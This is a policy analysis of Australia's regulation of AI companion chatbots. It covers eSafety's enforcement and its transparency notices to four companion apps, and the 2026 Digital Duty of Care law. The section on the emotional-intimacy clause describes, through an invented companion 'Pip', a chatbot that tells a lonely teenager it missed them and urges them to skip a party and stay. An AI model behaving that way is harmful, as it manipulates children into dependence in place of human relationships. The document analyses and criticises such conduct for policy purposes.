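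eSafety took its first action under the Age-Restricted Material Codes on 19 May 2026, against a "nudify" service that makes fake sexual images from photographs of real people. According to eSafety (2026), the service's Argentina-based provider had not responded to the regulator, and the service was getting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. eSafety gave the provider 14 days to comply. If the provider refused, eSafety could seek a penalty or order search engines to delist the service. Delisting may be the more practical threat against a company with no presence in Australia.

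eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) classifies the service as Tier 1 and finds that it lacked age assurance both for generating pornography and for viewing it. The same two measures apply to a stand-alone companion app with the same risk profile, so eSafety could use this route against one.

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists two more actions under these codes up to 20 November 2026. One, in June, concerned the same two failures at another unnamed service. The other, in November, concerned a relevant electronic service that had not carried out risk assessments or given eSafety its risk profile when asked. eSafety has not publicly identified any of the three as a companion chatbot, though it withheld all the names and either of the last two could be one. The list mentions no fine in any of these cases.

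Stand-alone apps don't have to report publicly on their compliance. eSafety can request a report from those in Tiers 1 and 2, but none are due before March 2027.

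## What have companies and Parliament done since?

On 16 October 2025, about five weeks after registering the last of the codes, eSafety sent transparency notices to the companies behind four AI companions: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked how each company had protected children between 1 July and 30 September 2025, before the codes' main duties began. A company that didn't answer faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety.

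In eSafety's survey, 5% of children had used Character.AI, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. The last two figures come from fewer than ten children each. eSafety says that sending a company a notice didn't in itself mean the regulator was more worried about that company than about others. The findings it published in March 2026 cover only these four apps and leave out the assistants that far more children use.

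### What did the four companies report?

None of the four companies had robust age assurance. They relied on app store ratings, users' stated ages, or both. The ratings did little to keep children out, because Apple's age checks at the time applied only when a parent had turned on parental controls. Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi said they banned or suspended users they found to be under the minimum age, while Chai took no action against such users.

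Weak age checks matter more on some apps than on others. Chai and Chub AI let users switch explicit material on and off, and Nomi let users write a companion's backstory, inclinations and boundaries. Character.AI filtered explicit material for everyone and had a separate version for under-18s, with stricter filters and fewer characters. But a child who gave a false age could presumably use the adult version.

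Character.AI also directed users to help when their messages matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. In the under-18 version it checked the chatbot's replies as well. eSafety found that the other three did not direct users to help, though their explanations differed:

- Chub AI did not look for self-harm in users' messages at all.
- Nomi said its language model learned in training to recognise distress and respond with empathy.
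- Chai said it passed such messages to a separate model that provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm".

If Chai's "resources" included a helpline, its answer seems to conflict with eSafety's finding, and eSafety doesn't explain the difference. Character.AI's list of terms can also miss a teenager who is in serious trouble but doesn't use any of the listed words.

Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, including 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, and five engineers who spent at least half their time on it. eSafety considered this limited, given how many people reportedly use the service. Chai counted 6.5 safety staff, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Chub AI and Nomi, a company of seven people, had no dedicated safety staff.

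Each app runs on several AI models, and eSafety asked whether the companies checked what those models produced. Character.AI said it checked the output of all its models. Chub AI didn't check any, but said it had chosen models it believed were less likely to generate adult content, although its app has a switch for explicit material. Nomi checked some of its models, but eSafety's report gives conflicting figures for how many. The main text gives 17% as the share of Nomi's models with no check for self-harm in their output, while the chart description gives 83%.

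eSafety published little about dependence. It asked whether the apps told users how long they had been chatting, and Character.AI said it notified under-18s after an hour. The other three reported no robust safeguards within their apps. The findings contain no figures on how long children spent with companions, although the companies presumably have them. Those figures could have tested the claim about four to five hours a day.

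The companies supplied all these answers themselves. eSafety did not run technical tests or check the claims independently, and it does not comment on how well the safety tools worked. Its findings therefore don't distinguish a filter that misses half of what it should catch from one that catches everything. Chub AI had no error rates for its tools, and Nomi no longer recorded them for some of its tools. The companies' admissions are probably more reliable than their reassurances, since a company has little reason to invent a failing when it writes to its regulator.

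### Did the notices change the apps?

All four companies reported changes by the time eSafety published the findings.

| Company | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Introduced age assurance and ended open-ended chat for Australian under-18s | Early 2026 |
| Chai | Ended free access to chat in Australia | By 8 March 2026 |
| Nomi | Promised more age assurance and reported work on detecting self-harm and child sexual abuse material | After the notices |
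| Chub AI | Withdrew from Australia | 1 October 2025, according to eSafety's report |

eSafety's media release lists Chub AI's withdrawal among the changes since the companies received their notices, but its report dates the withdrawal to 1 October, 15 days before the notices went out. Both accounts could be right if eSafety was already in contact with the company. The report says Chub AI decided to leave while eSafety was "engaging" providers about protecting children. The date could also be wrong, because when eSafety announced the notices, it called Chub AI a popular provider and didn't mention that it had left. If the date is correct, the notice can't have caused the withdrawal, though earlier pressure from eSafety might have.

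The withdrawal may also be easy to get around. Before it left, Chub AI told Australians who searched for some companions that the law restricted the content, and added "Please use a VPN". A VPN can hide which country a user is in, so it could also get around a block on Australian users.

In late October 2025, about two weeks after the notices, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s worldwide. This change affects more children than any other, but eSafety can claim only part of the credit. The company was facing lawsuits in the United States, including one over Sewell Setzer's death, and an Australian request for information is unlikely to have been the main reason for a worldwide change. The notice or the approaching codes may have had more influence on the age checks for Australian users.

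Chai told eSafety that it offered no free access in Australia "as of March 8th, 2026", the day before most of the codes' duties began. This timing makes the codes more likely than the notice to have prompted the change. Charging will keep out some children who can't pay, but it doesn't establish anyone's age. It is also an awkward fix because the advisory warned that children attached to a companion may overspend on it.

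Of the four changes, Nomi's promises are the easiest to connect with the notices, because it made them in its dealings with eSafety, but they are also the least substantial. The most concrete step Nomi described was a hidden instruction, added to every companion after the reporting period, to refuse child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm.

### What does the Digital Duty of Care require?

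Even with the codes and the notices, eSafety had no direct rule against making a child dependent on a chatbot. Parliament added one on 25 November 2026, when it passed the Digital Duty of Care law.

On 8 September, the Australian Government published a draft of its *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), which amends the Online Safety Act. The House of Representatives passed a revised bill on 28 October. The opposition Coalition was against it, so the government needed the Greens, a minor party, to get it through the Senate. The government and the Greens made a deal on 24 November. The Senate passed the bill the next day by 36 votes to 23, and the House gave its final approval by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

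Under the new law, companies must look for foreseeable risks and reduce them before anyone is hurt. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) lists several duties. Companies must assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. They must strengthen protections for under-18s against pornography and material about suicide and eating disorders. Users will be able to turn off algorithmic feeds and will have to prove their age to see pornography.

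*Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law takes effect in a year, around late November 2027. Low-risk services are exempt, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, gave a café's website as an example. A companion app that children use would have trouble arguing that it is low-risk.

The Greens won two changes that could matter for companion apps. People will be able to sue, alone or as a group, a company that breaches its duty, which would give Australian parents in Megan Garcia's position a new basis for a claim. People will also be able to take complaints to a separate body, which should be faster than going to court.

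The other change was to the maximum penalty, which the government had set at A$109 million. Stan gives the new maximum as A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, while ABC News describes an increase from A$109 million to 5% of global revenue. The difference matters for small companies, because 5% of revenue exceeds A$109 million only when a company earns more than about A$2.2 billion a year. The percentage is therefore aimed at companies like Google and Meta. A company the size of Nomi would face a far larger maximum penalty if the law keeps A$109 million as an alternative.

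The new law also affects the rules that eSafety has only just started to enforce. Under the September draft, the new regime was to replace the existing codes and standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*. Stan likewise reports that the law replaces the current mix of codes and safety rules. The Age-Restricted Material Codes may therefore last less than two years, and transparency notices will need a new legal basis. Parliament seems to have planned for this need, as the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists transparency measures and access to data for researchers among the bill's main provisions.

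### What is the rule on emotional intimacy?

Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House, proposed the chatbot clause, and the government accepted it. In a speech the night before the House voted, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for Parliament.

The clause adds a type of chatbot behaviour to the bill's list of harms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which quotes the Guardian, the House passed wording that covers anything a chatbot produces or does that both "simulates emotional intimacy" and "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it" as a substitute for relationships with people.

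This is close to the second risk in eSafety's advisory, dependency and social withdrawal. It is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* described a ban on chatbots that seek emotional intimacy and didn't mention children or dependence. Telecompaper noted that the amendment doesn't stop children from using chatbots.

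Pip, the invented companion from the discussion of the codes, shows what difference the clause could make. Suppose a lonely 16-year-old talks to Pip every night. Under the clause, the result would depend on how Pip behaved:

| Pip's behaviour | Simulates intimacy? | Fosters dependence in place of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the teenager's homework every night | No | No, even if the teenager can't manage without it |
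| Says it cares, and suggests calling a friend | Yes | Probably not |
| Says it missed the teenager, and asks them to skip a party and stay | Yes | Yes |
| Is warm and always available, and the teenager gradually stops seeing friends | Yes | Unclear |

The quoted clause clearly covers only the third case. Some children in eSafety's survey had already described similar behaviour. The wording does not depend on how a company markets its product, so the clause could apply to ChatGPT as well as to Character.AI.

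The Senate appears to have kept the clause. On the day the law passed, Stan reported that it would bar AI chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children, and the Greens' reported changes mainly concerned lawsuits, complaints and fines. But Stan was paraphrasing, so the final wording could differ from the version the House passed in October, and even a small change could matter. If the law dropped the part about dependence, for example, the second case in the table would become a problem for Pip's owner.

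### Can a company tell when a child is dependent?

The fourth case in the table is the hardest and may be the most common. The European Union faces the same difficulty with its proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, which would make companies avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company can test for a harm that may emerge only over time.

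Both questions apply to the Australian clause, though its wording makes them partly easier to answer. A tester can often see in one conversation whether a chatbot "encourages" dependence, such as when it asks the child to stay or criticises the child's friends. Finding out whether it "fosters" dependence may take months. The company would also need to know whether the child was seeing less of other people, which it can't reliably tell from its own logs. Even if the child was, they may have been lonely before using the chatbot.

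A company could reduce its legal risk by making its chatbot less warm towards children or by keeping them out. But many children in eSafety's survey had felt liked or accepted by a chatbot, so either change could remove something they value. The company would also need some form of age assurance to know which users were children.

Johnson and Ambrose (2026), in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, object to the bill's definitions more generally. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, they argue that broad definitions make compliance harder and that rules should target "demonstrable harms". Dependence on chatbots is hard to classify as a demonstrable harm because there is still little evidence that companions cause it in children. Almost four weeks before the Greens' deal, they also warned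 that letting people sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits.

The Senate committee examined the clarity of the duty and the definition of harm to children. Wells's simpler public defence was that whoever builds a product should be responsible for its risks. That is a good reason to put the burden on companies instead of parents, as Inman Grant had argued when she launched the advisory, but it doesn't help a company determine what counts as emotional intimacy.

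### Will the law lead to censorship?

The political debate was mostly about free speech. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "authoritarian" and a blank cheque for political censorship. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, a response to the September draft, accepted that children need protection but objected that the draft had inadequate safeguards for free speech and journalism and gave the communications minister too much power.

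The United States also objected. Its ambassador, David Brat, said that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and fines of up to 5% of global revenue would together push platforms to censor lawful speech, and that the law would burden American companies more than their competitors. In September the US embassy had criticised rules that could require every platform to use the same design, such as feeds in date order.

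Albanese replied that the law gives Australians more choice over what they see, "rather than someone in the United States deciding" for them. This defends the switch for algorithmic feeds, but it doesn't answer Brat's point about what a company will do when it can't tell whether a post is illegal. A company facing a very large fine has a reason to remove too much. Wells said that the 5% maximum falls between Canada's 3% and the EU's 6%, and that European courts tend to impose only part of the maximum.

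eSafety also rejected the warning about free speech. According to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*, it argued that internet companies rely on engagement to make money. That helps explain why companies might not fix harmful design voluntarily. It is less useful against the claim that they will delete lawful posts.

These objections are weaker against the chatbot clause than against the rest of the law. A companion chatbot's plea to a child not to log off isn't anyone's political opinion, and stopping it wouldn't silence another user. But Character.AI's owner argued in the Setzer case that a chatbot's output was protected speech, so companies may try a similar argument in Australia.

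By contrast, a UTS commentary on the September draft (2026) argued that the duty was too narrow, because it focused on harmful content and conduct and would probably not cover risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights. In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, four out of five experts thought the draft was strong enough to take on the big technology companies.

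Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. The duty starts in late 2027, so eSafety may have only months to enforce it before the election. The Senate would have to agree to a repeal. Because the law replaces the industry codes, repealing it without restoring the codes could leave children with less protection from companion apps than they have now.
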